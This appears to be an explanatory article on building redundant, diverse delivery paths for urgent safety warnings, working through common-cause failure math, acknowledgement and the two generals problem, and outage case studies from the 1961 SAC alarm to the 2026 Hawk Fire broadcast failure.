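# Redundant Delivery Paths for Urgent Safety Alerts

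## What is an alert path, and where can it break?

An alert path is the route a warning takes from the person or sensor that raises it to the person who can act on it. A smoke alarm in a bedroom has a path a few metres long. A warning from a gas network or a chemical plant may pass through several organisations and a lot of equipment. Planners give such systems extra paths because the event that calls for a warning can also cut the line that would have carried it.

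In June 2012 a windstorm crossed the American Midwest and Mid-Atlantic and left millions of people without 911 service, in some places for days. Eleven emergency call centres in West Virginia could not receive calls for up to twelve hours, according to *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), an order by the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, that rewrote its reliability rules for 911 networks. The FCC's inquiry found that telephone companies could largely have avoided or reduced the damage by following established industry practices. Extra delivery paths are only a partial remedy, though, because a warning can also fail at points they do not bypass.

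### One warning, eight steps

In an invented example, a sensor at a gas company's pressure station detects methane at 2:10 a.m. The station is at the end of a street of forty houses. A controller at the company's night desk, an hour's drive away, sees the reading and decides to alert the fire service. She types a short message to the duty officer. The fire service's message system checks that the message came from the gas company, and a mobile network carries it to the officer's phone. The tone wakes him, and he sends a crew to evacuate the street.

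*Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a study by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, gives a similar example. Water-level sensors in a Colorado creek detect a sudden rise, the National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning, and the county's emergency coordinator writes an alert. A federal server authenticates it, and mobile carriers broadcast it from the towers in the threatened area. The example ends there, but people still have to look at their phones and leave their houses.

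The table gives one typical failure for each step. A channel is the technical means of carrying the message, such as a text message, telephone call or radio, so it is only one part of the path.

| Step | A typical failure | Can a second channel repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The sensor has drifted and shows a normal reading | No |
| 2. Decision to warn | The controller takes the reading for one more false alarm and waits | No |
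| 3. Composition | The message leaves out the name of the street | Partly, if the officer can ask questions over it |
| 4. Authentication | The controller's login has expired and the system rejects her message | Partly, if the officer can check who she is in another way |
| 5. Transmission | The nearest mobile mast has no power | Yes, if the second channel does not need that mast |
| 6. Receipt by a device | The officer's phone has a flat battery | Yes, if the second channel ends at another device |
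| 7. Notice by a person | The phone makes no sound and the officer sleeps on | Partly, if the second channel is louder or reaches somebody else |
| 8. Action | The officer reads the message but has no crew free | No |

Adding a channel clearly fixes only two of the eight cases, largely because there is no message to carry until somebody decides to warn. A second telephone line doesn't help with detecting the danger or deciding to warn. A second sensor would help with detection, and a second person with the authority to warn would help with the decision.

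Hesitation at the second step is a real problem. Before Hurricane Katrina came ashore in 2005, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama could have used the Emergency Alert System, which puts warnings on radio and television, but did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). The Weather Service had issued its own warnings, and Louisiana's governor announced the evacuation of New Orleans at a press conference. But the report also mentions that some officials reportedly avoid the system for fear of causing panic, a problem that more transmitters would not solve.

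Authentication can delay an alert on every channel at once. US officials send public alerts through IPAWS, a federal gateway that checks the sender and then passes a single message to many networks. A local authority needs federal authorisation and approved software to use it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 count in which local authorities with that access covered 70% of the population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which delays it on every network the gateway feeds.

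The "partly" entry for composition is perhaps the easiest to overrate, because a second channel that repeats the text also repeats any mistake in it. A telephone call is better because the officer can ask which street. Backups further down the list lose this advantage because they are slow, so every question takes a long time. Emergency planners therefore tell senders to use fixed forms on these channels, so that the first message contains everything the receiver needs.

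Whether a person notices an alert depends a lot on how the channel behaves on their device. The National Academies note that the tone American phones play for emergency broadcasts overrides the owner's ringer volume. An ordinary text message does not, so it could fail to wake someone at two in the morning.

### Sent, delivered, read and acted on

A controller who reports that she has warned the fire service may mean that her message was sent, delivered, read or acted on, and each of these can be true without the next. "Sent" means that the message left her system, and "delivered" means that it reached a device or a mailbox. "Read" means that a person understood it, and "acted on" means that somebody is responding, for example by clearing the street.

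An email can count as delivered even if nobody has read it. *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) uses "delivered" for a message that has reached the address the sender gave, and handing the message to a mailing list already counts. The paper also gives an example in which a mail server keeps trying to pass on a message, reports a delay after a few hours, and reports failure only after a few days. If a gas leak alert is sent by email, the absence of an error message in the first hour is therefore little evidence that the alert arrived.

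Even a read receipt does not confirm that anyone has read the message. *RFC 8098* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the internet standard for such receipts, defines "displayed" to mean that a mail program has shown the message to someone reading the mailbox, with "no guarantee that the content has been read or understood". It defines "processed" to mean that software has handled the message without showing it to anyone, in which case the mailbox may have no human user. None of the standard's terms means that the recipient did what the message asked.

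Suppose the controller's message goes to the address of an officer who has retired. The mail server accepts it, her screen shows "delivered", and she turns to the next alarm. This is a silent failure, in which the sender wrongly believes that the warning has arrived. It is worse than an open failure, which at least prompts her to try something else. The usual protection is an acknowledgement, a reply showing that the warning arrived. How much protection it gives depends on whether a machine or a responsible person sent it.

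### Redundancy and diversity

The primary path is the route the sender uses first. A fallback path is a route for when the primary path fails or nobody confirms receipt. Redundancy means having more than one path that can deliver the same warning.

A plan can list several alert paths and still have no redundancy if they all depend on the same connection. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a plan that lists email, Facebook and texting as three separate levels. If all three run over one phone's cellular data connection, they all fail when that connection fails. For the same reason, internet telephony is a poor backup for a failed data network.

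The plan lacks diversity, which is redundancy whose paths differ in technology, supplier, power, location or staff, so that one cause is less likely to stop them all. When one event or shared part disables several paths together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. How much a second path improves the chance of delivery depends heavily on how much it shares with the first.

The FCC counts two circuits as physically diverse only if they have no common point where a single failure would bring down both. Circuits that share a fibre-optic cable or a circuit board fail this test, even if their data streams are logically separate. The gas company may buy lines from two suppliers and still fail because both run through the same duct. An alert path also includes the people who operate it, so both lines depend on the controller if she is the only person on shift who knows how to use them.

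Some warnings need an out-of-band path, one that does not depend on the system that is failing, under attack or the subject of the warning. This differs from diversity, which compares paths with each other. Suppose intruders caused the leak by breaking into the gas company's network. The controller's email and desk telephone may both run on that network, and so may the address book with the duty officer's number. MITRE, a US research organisation that works for the government, warns in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) that cyber incidents can cascade from the network first hit to dependent systems and customers. In its planning sheet for emergency contacts, PNNL, a US national laboratory, asks for a fallback that can survive whatever disabled the primary path. It also tells organisations to keep the contact list offline and print copies regularly. For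 the controller, a mobile phone on an outside network and a printed contact list in a drawer might be enough.

Fallbacks can also fail unnoticed because nobody uses them on ordinary days. A radio link can break in March without anyone knowing until the leak in October. To catch such failures, the equipment sends a test signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If a signal is missing, the operators know that the path is broken.

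### One path after another, or all at once

With several paths in hand, a sender can use them in order or together.

A PACE plan ranks delivery methods as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The controller's plan might start with a text message, then move to a telephone call, a radio call, and finally a colleague who drives to the fire station. CISA says the plan should name the trigger for each change of level, and planners should check that no level relies on a method that has already failed. It also warns that messages generally take longer and carry less information at lower levels. For example, the controller can email a map of the station but can only describe it over the radio. The last levels may also need trained people who are not on site at night.

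Sequential sending is vulnerable to silent failures because the sender tries the next path only after learning that the current one has failed. Escalation addresses this by treating silence as failure. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender tries another path or another person. The controller might wait five minutes for a reply to her text before telephoning, which delays the alert by five minutes if the text fails.

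Simultaneous sending avoids the wait. IPAWS passes one authenticated alert to radio and television stations, mobile networks, weather radio and internet services at the same time, so nobody has to work out which of them is down. Using several channels at once also lets them make up for each other's weaknesses. The National Academies reproduce a comparison of thirteen public warning channels by speed, coverage and detail. Phone alerts were very fast and widespread but could do little more than alert people (they were limited to 90 characters at the time). Newspapers could give full explanations but were very slow. Weather radio did well on all three measures, but it reaches only people who own a special receiver.

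The two methods are easy to combine. The controller could text and ring the officer in the same minute, then escalate to his deputy if neither gets an answer. That seems the better choice for a leak beside forty houses, but if the warning can wait until morning, the main effect would be to wake people up.

### A warning to the public and a notice to a duty officer

So far the controller has written to one person. The residents need a warning too, and that is a different kind of message.

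The sender of a public warning does not know the recipients by name, expects no replies, and considers the warning a success if it reaches most people in the area. Some people will always miss it. Americans can turn off most categories of phone alert, though not presidential ones. Local services that require registration reach only the people who sign up, which leaves out many, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because no single channel reaches everyone, it makes sense to send public warnings through several channels at once.

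A notice to a duty officer has one intended reader. If the officer misses it, nothing happens, even if the system works for 95% of recipients. But the sender can require a reply by a deadline and call someone else if none comes, which would be impossible with a crowd.

Such a notice also needs an intake point, which is the address, telephone line, portal or duty desk where an organisation receives urgent notices. The FCC describes a 911 call centre, a familiar example, as a point designated to receive emergency calls and route them to emergency personnel. Senders tend to plan their own half of the path and assume the other half works. CISA asks for working systems and trained users at both ends. If nobody reads the fire service's urgent mailbox between 6 pm and 8 am, an alert sent to it overnight will go unread until morning, even if the controller uses four diverse paths, and the fire service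 won't know to wake the people on the street.

An urgent AI incident notice is a message about harm or imminent danger involving an AI system, sent to someone who must act within hours or a few days. It is much more like a message to a duty officer than a public warning, because it goes to a particular developer, regulator or affected company. The sender has to know which intake point to use and whether anyone is monitoring it.

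## How much does a second path add?

Suppose a gas company alerts its duty officer by text message, and the messages fail 5% of the time. The company then adds a radio link that also fails 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the radio will fail on 5% of the occasions when the text fails, so both will fail 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 alerts.

In general, if n independent paths each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is p multiplied by itself n times:

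pⁿ

A third path with a 5% failure rate would bring the overall failure rate to one in 8,000. If the paths differ in quality, the planner multiplies their different failure rates. Even a fairly crude fallback can be worth having. A radio that fails one time in five would be a bad choice as the only path, but as an independent fallback for the text messages it would cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%.

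All of this assumes that the two paths are independent, meaning that a failure of the text message doesn't make a failure of the radio any more likely. Two apps on one phone fail this condition completely, and most pairs of paths meet it only partly.

### Allowing for a shared cause

Reliability engineers often describe partial dependence with the beta-factor model. They assume that a share β of each path's failures comes from causes that disable every path at once, and that the rest come from causes that affect only that path. With p = 5% and β = 10%, a path fails 0.5% of the time from a shared cause and 4.5% of the time from its own faults.

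Two paths can then fail together in either of two ways. A shared cause can stop both, with probability βp, or each can develop its own fault at the same time, with probability ((1 − β)p)². The chance that both fail is roughly the sum:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

(The sum double-counts the rare case in which both things happen, but with these numbers the error is only about 0.001 percentage points.)

In the example this gives 0.5% + 0.20%, or about 0.70%, nearly three times the figure for independent paths. The second path is still well worth adding, because it cuts failures from 5% to 0.70%. A third path adds much less. The chance of three separate faults at once is about 0.01%, but the shared cause still stops every path 0.5% of the time, so the total is 0.51%, and adding more paths cannot bring it below 0.5%.

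The table gives the chance that every path fails for several values of β, with p at 5% throughout.

| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Two paths | Three paths | Floor for any number of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A company that starts with two paths and a β of 10% does slightly better by halving β than by adding a third path (0.48% against 0.51%). Halving β also lowers the floor for any path it adds later. The gas company might halve β by moving one of its lines out of the duct that both suppliers use.

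The independence formula hides this choice, and its error grows as a plan adds paths. With β at 10%, the true failure rate is about three times the formula's answer for two paths and about forty times its answer for three. A plan with five or six paths can therefore have a calculated failure rate near zero while most of the remaining risk comes from one shared cable.

### One officer at the end of every path

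The calculation so far covers only delivery to the officer's devices. Suppose he is available to respond 90% of the time. He can respond to a warning only if at least one path works and he is available, so the planner multiplies the two chances. The result is 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, with a single path and 99.3% × 90%, or 89.4%, with the two paths from the example.

Perfect paths would only bring it to 90%, so after buying the second path, the company could gain at most 0.6 percentage points from more radios and telephone lines, however much it spent.

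Adding a deputy would help far more. If she is also available 90% of the time and both paths can reach either person, at least one of them is available 99% of the time and the warning gets through 98.3% of the time. This again assumes independence. If the same event, such as a retirement party, makes both of them unavailable, the deputy adds no protection.

### Failure rates from quiet days

A figure like 5% usually comes from a log of tests and routine messages. Most of these are sent in ordinary weather, with the power on and the network lightly loaded, and an emergency can change all three conditions.

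Suppose storms occupy 1% of the year and each path fails half the time during them. Each path's failure rate over the year would be 5.45%, compared with 5% if there were no storms, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. A planner who squares the yearly rate would expect both paths to fail at once about 0.3% of the time. But during a storm they both fail 25% of the time, even if nothing connects them except the weather. If the storm also ruptures a gas main, there is a 25% chance that neither path delivers the alert.

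The two paths share no equipment, but the same storms affect both, so their failures look partly dependent over the whole year. Both paths are down at once about 0.5% of the time, rather than the 0.3% expected if they failed independently.

Two alert paths can fail together if they share a location. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, divides its Northern Virginia data centres into "Availability Zones", which are physically separate sites designed to isolate failures from each other. On 29 June 2012, a large electrical storm set off a service disruption in one of these zones (AWS, 2012). A company with its main alert system and its backup in that zone could have lost both on a night when people in the area might well have needed warnings.

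Planners can deal with this by estimating failure rates separately for each emergency they care about. For a flood, they would ask which paths still work with the ground floor under water. Some will probably find that none do, which they could not have learned from an average of the test log.

### Why β is hard to estimate

With the numbers in the example, a shared cause stops both paths once in 200 attempts. A company that tests its paths monthly would see this about once every 17 years. A long period without a double failure is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. After 100 tests without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The company would need roughly 600 tests without a double failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, which would take fifty years of monthly testing.

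When both paths fail, somebody has to find out whether the failures had one cause. In the example, about two in seven double failures would be coincidences, but people tend to suspect a common cause anyway. Over five days in November 2026, Americans saw a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flight departures, a failure at the payroll company Workday, a software bug that disrupted online banking and a system failure at United Airlines. Rumours of a blackout or a major cyberattack followed, according to FOX Chicago's *FEMA pushes back on blackout rumors ahead of nationwide emergency alert test*. Cybersecurity expert Ian Marlow told the station that the incidents were technical glitches and that there had been no coordinated attack.

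Borrowing a value of β from another organisation is risky, because β depends on that organisation's ducts, suppliers and shifts. Published outages are also a biased sample, since companies write long reports when everything fails and rarely mention when the fallback worked. And engineers usually remove a shared part once they find it, so the record describes the system as it was before the fix.

The model is also a simplification, because every failure in it hits either one path or all of them. In practice, a power cut might stop two paths out of three. For these reasons, it is probably best to try several values of β and treat the results as a rough guide. Looking directly for the parts the paths share is more useful, and several well-documented failures show where those parts tend to be.

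### One junction in Colorado

On 24 November 1961, US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers from Omaha, Nebraska, lost contact with both the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and NORAD, the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, at the same time.

Fryklund (1962) described the incident in the Washington Star four months later, in *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*. At about 5 a.m., lights on a board in Omaha indicated a problem with the warning radars. Officers tried to check with Colorado Springs and found the lines dead, though in theory duplicate circuits made a simultaneous loss impossible. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, sent his alert bombers, loaded with hydrogen bombs, to the runways. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes.

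The officers' reasoning was sound if the lines were independent. Two separate circuits would almost never break in the same minute by chance, so an attack became a serious possibility. But the backup lines "all ran together at one point", as Fryklund put it. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, traces the failure to a single AT&T switch in Colorado. According to the fact sheet, AT&T had assured the government that it was providing redundant circuits but had not done so.

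Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the official Air Force history, helps to explain how a fault in Colorado could cut Omaha off from Greenland. It describes two very different routes south from Thule. One was a submarine cable to Newfoundland, followed by microwave relays through Canada and the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, and had become fully operational only ten weeks before the alarm. The routes differed for thousands of kilometres, but both ended at Colorado Springs, where NORAD's display centre passed the radar data on to SAC. Ray does not mention the alarm, so the link between it and this layout is an inference.

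Accounts disagree about what broke, and the Pentagon declined to say at the time. Mental Floss' *7 close calls* blames an overheated motor at a relay station, while the blog *Defcon diaries* (2014) blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs. Accounts also differ on how the incident ended. In Fryklund's version, the lines came back. In the others, SAC learned through an out-of-band path that there had been no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits a bomber circling over Thule that reached the radar station, and *Defcon diaries* credits short-wave radio.

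Every version has the single shared point. By the time Fryklund wrote, engineers had separated the lines so they no longer ran together anywhere.

### Repair tools inside the broken network

A status page is also an alert path, because customers check it to see whether a service has failed. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer entered part of a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from the company's storage service, S3, in Northern Virginia. S3 then stopped handling requests there. For the first two hours, staff could not update the entries for individual services on the AWS status page because the console they used to edit it depended on S3, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). In the meantime, they posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page. AWS later changed the console to run in several regions.

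That repair removed one shared part, but another became apparent in December 2021, when a surge of connections overloaded the internal network that AWS uses for monitoring and other basic services. The status page had a standby region, but the congestion interfered with the switch to it, and the first successful updates came 52 minutes after the trouble began (AWS, 2021). Customers also had difficulty opening support cases for nearly seven hours, because the support centre used the same internal network. AWS's engineers lost their live monitoring data as well.

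A standby therefore helps only if the mechanism that switches to it works. AWS promised a new support system that would run actively in several regions at once, so it would not need to switch. The gas company has a similar weakness if the controller's software for moving her message to a second carrier runs on a server in the flooded basement.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was worse because it also stopped the people who were trying to repair it. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them, and a bug prevented an auditing tool from blocking it. As a safety feature, Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, withdraw from the internet when they cannot reach a data centre, so nobody could find them even though they were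 still running.

Many of the engineers' internal tools depended on the same DNS. Facebook (2021) also wrote that both its primary and its "out-of-band network access" were down. Facebook did not explain what the out-of-band access shared with the backbone, but despite its name, it was not independent of the backbone. The company had to send people to the data centres, where entering the buildings and then working on the machines took longer because Facebook had secured both against tampering. Communications of the ACM summarises news reports that staff also could not log on to the tools they used for work and communication.

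Facebook decided to keep the strict physical security and accept slower repairs in a rare event like this one. The main change it announced was that it would look for ways to simulate the loss of the whole backbone, which its drills had never covered. Engineers already practised the loss of a service, a data centre or an entire region, and that experience helped them restart safely.

### Two services from one supplier

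Households and businesses often treat a mobile phone as the backup for a landline or an internet connection. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian carrier Rogers lost wireless and fixed-line service together, and full service took 26 hours to return. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (Xona Partners, 2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, reports that these customers included companies that ran electronic payments. Customers also lost access to 911, according to Zimonjic (2024) of the public broadcaster CBC.

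The shared part was Rogers' IP core, the central network that manages and directs data traffic. The company's wireless and fixed-line services both used it, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the 'Catastrophic' Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage* reports that a configuration error during an upgrade of the core flooded the main routers with data and crashed them. A customer with both a Rogers mobile phone and a Rogers home line therefore had no working path that day.

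Cartt.ca, a telecommunications news site, reported that Rogers had since configured its core routers to guard against such flooding and dealt with weaknesses in the network its engineers use to manage its other networks. In July 2024, two years after the outage, the regulator accepted that these measures had addressed the cause. But Rogers was still working to separate its wireless and fixed-line cores, and CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* required it to report on its progress by July 2025.

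Office software raises the same question, because many organisations buy both email and chat from Microsoft. On 12 November 2026 Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook mailboxes at work and school, failed for users in many countries. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made its gateway servers unresponsive under load. Three otherwise normal conditions exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, North American traffic was at its peak, and some traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the mail gateways. Teams, which many offices would have chosen as their fallback for email, was therefore using some of the same servers.

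Core Teams messaging and meetings largely continued during the mail outage, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026), although calendars failed and some organisations could not start new chats. An organisation that tried Teams when its email failed would probably have got an urgent message through that afternoon. In the morning, Teams might have failed while email still worked. IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat* describes a separate Teams fault that Microsoft fixed about 45 minutes before reporting the mail trouble.

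So β for this pair is somewhere between zero and one, and a single day is too little evidence to estimate it more closely. IBTimes UK also reports that an earlier outage, on 22 January 2026, affected Outlook and Teams together.

Shared suppliers also depend on other suppliers. The November fault disrupted the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services to Microsoft 365, so it could affect customers through another company's product. Some people also couldn't open Microsoft's status page, and some pages in the admin centre failed to load. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* that Microsoft responded by declaring an internal "Code Red".

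### A dependency list

In these cases, the people relying on the paths often had no reason to see the shared part from day to day. A simple way to look for it is to list the power, carrier, cloud, identity login, supplier, building and staff that each path needs. The gas company's list might begin like this.

| | Text message | Desk telephone | Handheld radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Office mains | Office mains | Own battery |
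| Carrier | Carrier A's internet line, then a mobile network | Carrier A's internet line | None |
| Cloud | Provider B, one region | Provider B, same region | None |
| Identity login | Company account | Company account | None |
| Supplier | Messaging firm | Telephone firm | Radio firm |
| Building | Control room | Control room | Control room |
| Staff | The night controller | The night controller | The night controller |

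The planner then reads along each row and marks any entry that appears more than once. The text message and the telephone share their power, internet line, cloud region and login, which a list of suppliers would not show because they come from different firms. The radio uses none of these, but all three paths depend on the same control room and controller. If the room fills with smoke or the controller is ill, the company has no way to send an alert.

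A full list also covers the receiving end, where the fire service may have put its telephone and radio base station on one electrical circuit. It should include any equipment that switches between paths, because such equipment failed at AWS in 2021.

The difficult part is tracing each entry far enough back. For a messaging firm, the planner needs to ask which cloud region it uses, which carrier brings its traffic into the building and what happens if that carrier fails. Cloud regions deserve particular attention because many suppliers can end up in the same one. AWS has published accounts of disruptions in Northern Virginia in 2012, 2017 and 2021, and its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes another there. Logins are easy to forget because people think of them as part of the office rather than part of the path. A fault in a core authentication configuration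 caused a Microsoft 365 outage from 31 August to 3 September 2026.

Some suppliers won't know the answer, or will give one that is too reassuring. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, AT&T's assurance in 1961 was wrong, and nobody found out until the lines failed. It is safer to treat an unknown entry as shared until there is evidence otherwise, such as a map of the cable route.

The planner then takes each repeated entry, crosses it out everywhere and counts the paths that remain. If crossing out "company account" leaves only the radio, the company might give the controller a mobile phone that works without the login. The company doesn't need to eliminate every repeat. A shared building may be acceptable for a leak several kilometres away but not for a fire in the control room. Each path added to remove a repeat also needs maintenance and can cause confusion.

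The last step is to switch off the shared part and check whether the alert still gets through. On a quiet afternoon, after warning the fire service, the company can disconnect its internet line and ask the controller to reach the duty officer. If the radio needs a password from the company network, it is much better to find out in this test than during a leak at 2:10 a.m. The company also needs to check the list again after each office move, software upgrade or change of supplier, since any of these can make two separate paths share a part again.

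## How can a sender know that the warning arrived?

A path that passed last week's test can still fail tonight, so the gas company's controller needs to know whether this particular message has reached the duty officer. The controller can ask for a reply, but the reply can go missing too, and computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no number of further replies removes all doubt. Their proof helps planners separate the doubts that matter for a warning from those that a sender can ignore.

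### The two generals problem

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, where the enemy may catch them.

The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether it got through, so he can't safely attack yet. The second general receives it and sends a confirmation. He can't safely attack either, because if the enemy catches his messenger, the first general will stay in camp. The first general could confirm the confirmation, but then he wouldn't know whether that arrived. Each further confirmation tells its recipient that the previous message arrived, but its sender still doesn't know whether the new one did.

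No finite exchange of messages can solve the generals' problem. To see why, suppose one did, and consider its last message. The sender gets no answer to it, so he can't tell whether it arrived and must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or the sender might attack alone. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the generals can drop it. The same argument removes the last message of the shorter exchange, and so on until no messages remain. The generals then have to attack without having communicated at all. But they had no plan to attack until a message arranged one, so the exchange can't have worked.

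Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975, using two groups of gangsters instead of armies, and Jim Gray named it the Two Generals Paradox in 1978. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved that the generals can attack together only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. They also proved that messages over an unreliable link cannot create this common knowledge, so any plan that ensures neither general attacks alone also prevents them from attacking together.

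### What the proof leaves possible

The proof applies to two parties who must act together or not at all, and most warnings don't require this. If the duty officer learns of the leak, he should send a crew whether or not his reply reaches the controller. If his reply reaches her, she knows he has the warning. She doesn't need him to know that she knows, so one message and one reply are enough when both arrive.

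Silence is harder to interpret than a reply. Suppose the message and the reply each go missing 5% of the time, and the officer answers everything he receives. The controller will then hear nothing 9.75% of the time. In slightly more than half of these cases the officer never got the warning, and in the rest only the reply was lost. Because the controller can't tell which has happened, and an unnecessary repeat does little harm, it makes sense for her to assume the warning was lost and send it again. She should number her alerts, though, so that the officer doesn't mistake a repeat for a second leak.

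Repetition also raises the chance of success. If losses are independent, three attempts cut the chance of hearing nothing to about one in 1,000. Some senders have to rely on repetition alone because the receiver cannot answer, as with one-way broadcasts to submarines. But repeats over a single link are rarely independent. If the nearest mobile mast has no power, every repeated text message will fail.

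The two sides can also agree in advance on what each will do if it hears nothing. Halpern and Moses point out that a shared clock provides a limited way around their theorem, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Both sides can therefore act at a deadline without any message, although neither learns what the other has received.

The default action when no message arrives greatly affects how much harm a lost message can do. Suppose the gas company has shut off the supply while a crew repairs the pipe. Under one rule, the valve stays shut until the crew leader reports that the work is finished. Losing his report is fairly harmless, since it only leaves forty houses cold for longer than necessary. Under another rule, the company restores the gas at six o'clock unless the crew objects, so a lost objection could cause an explosion.

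### Whose reply counts

The controller's message passes through the fire service's message system, a mobile network and the officer's phone. Each can return a receipt, but the receipt confirms only that the message got that far.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a network cannot fully guarantee a function such as reliable delivery without help from the applications at its two ends. One of its examples is ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which notified the sender when a message reached the destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the other computer had acted on the message. Checks along the way can catch a fault sooner and help to locate it, but they can't replace a reply from the receiving application.

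An urgent warning has arrived only when it reaches a person who can act on it. An automatic receipt from an officer's phone confirms only that the phone received the warning, and he may still be asleep. If the system asks him to press a key, the acknowledgement comes from a responsible person, but a tired officer can press the key and go back to sleep. It is better to have him repeat the name of the street and say what he is going to do. This takes perhaps twenty seconds longer and also catches a wrong address. Even then, the controller won't know that anyone has acted until the crew reports from the street.

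### The Hawk Fire broadcasts

On the afternoon of 22 August 2026, the Hawk Fire spread down Peavine Mountain near Reno, Nevada. It burned more than 15,000 acres and destroyed 47 homes, according to KUNR (2026), a local public radio station. About 42,000 residents were under evacuation orders, according to Raby, Brook and Seewer in *Wildfire started by humans approaches Reno, Nevada, forcing thousands of evacuations*.

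A few hours into the Hawk Fire, Washoe County's emergency manager, Kelly Echeverria, logged into Rave, alert software owned by a Motorola subsidiary, to warn residents. Washoe County's *Alerts & Warnings* describes how Rave relays a message by several methods at once. The county's channels include phones, email, and radio and television through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Thousands of notifications went out to phones registered with the county, but the radio and television alerts never went out, as KUNR's *Emergency alert program may have failed during Hawk Fire* (2026) reported in September.

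Echeverria and her colleagues did not notice this failure and believed they were "in the clear", as she put it in KUNR's *Hawk Fire alert failure illustrates flaws in national system*. The county found out only in early September, after KUNR searched its own broadcast log, found no alerts for the fire and asked why. The successful phone notifications may have made the failure harder to notice, because residents were clearly receiving something. A sender who uses several paths at once needs a separate confirmation for each.

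The county and its vendor, Rave, disagree about the cause. According to Echeverria, Rave told the county that, judging by its records, she and a colleague had apparently not selected the EAS option. Echeverria insists that they had. She asked Rave to show her the records indicating that the box was unchecked, and she asked FEMA, which runs the federal gateway for public alerts, whether it had any trace of the messages. Rave did not respond in time for KUNR's story, so its position is public only through the county's account.

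Either version could be right. Missing a checkbox is an easy mistake during a fire, and people can confidently misremember a routine click. But software can also lose a selection, and a log written after that point would look the same as if nobody had made one. FEMA's records may not settle the matter. If they contain no alert, the failure could have occurred at the checkbox or inside Rave. If they do contain one, the fault probably lies later in the delivery path, and the checkbox dispute matters less.

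It is also unclear whether the missing broadcasts harmed anyone. KUNR's *Residents criticize Hawk Fire communication strategy* (2026) describes a household of three whose trailer burned down. One resident's son said they had received no evacuation notice. All three suffered severe burns, and one later died. KUNR does not link the case to the broadcast failure, and a broadcast alert would have helped only if somebody had a radio or television on.

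Two Nevada press groups later wrote to officials about what they called "recurring gaps" in the use of local news media during emergencies. Washoe County was preparing a response, according to KUNR's *Nevada journalists ask for review of Hawk Fire communications strategy* (2026). The county plans to keep using Rave but change its approach to the software.

A radio playing in the emergency office would probably have been enough for the county to catch the failure that day, even with the dispute over the checkbox unresolved. If staff had heard no alert within a few minutes, they could have sent it again or telephoned the stations.

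### Checking a public warning from the other end

A county can't ask 42,000 people to reply, but it can apply the end-to-end argument to a sample by checking a few receivers at known locations. A phone in each evacuation zone would show whether mobile alerts had arrived there, and a radio would do the same for broadcasts.

Such a check could have helped Los Angeles in January 2025. During the Palisades and Eaton fires, mobile evacuation alerts never reached four evacuation zones, according to a state audit described in the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). The county attributed the gap in one zone, in the middle of Altadena, to a system issue and said residents could have learned of the order in other ways, such as social media. The auditors could say only that the problem in the Palisades zones was "a result of either human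 or system errors".

The audit recommended that the state's emergency office verify through a second source that local agencies have sent their alerts, according to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*. This would be an improvement because the office would no longer rely on the sender's belief that the alert went out. But a second source that confirms only that an alert was sent could still miss a failure between the gateway and the phones.

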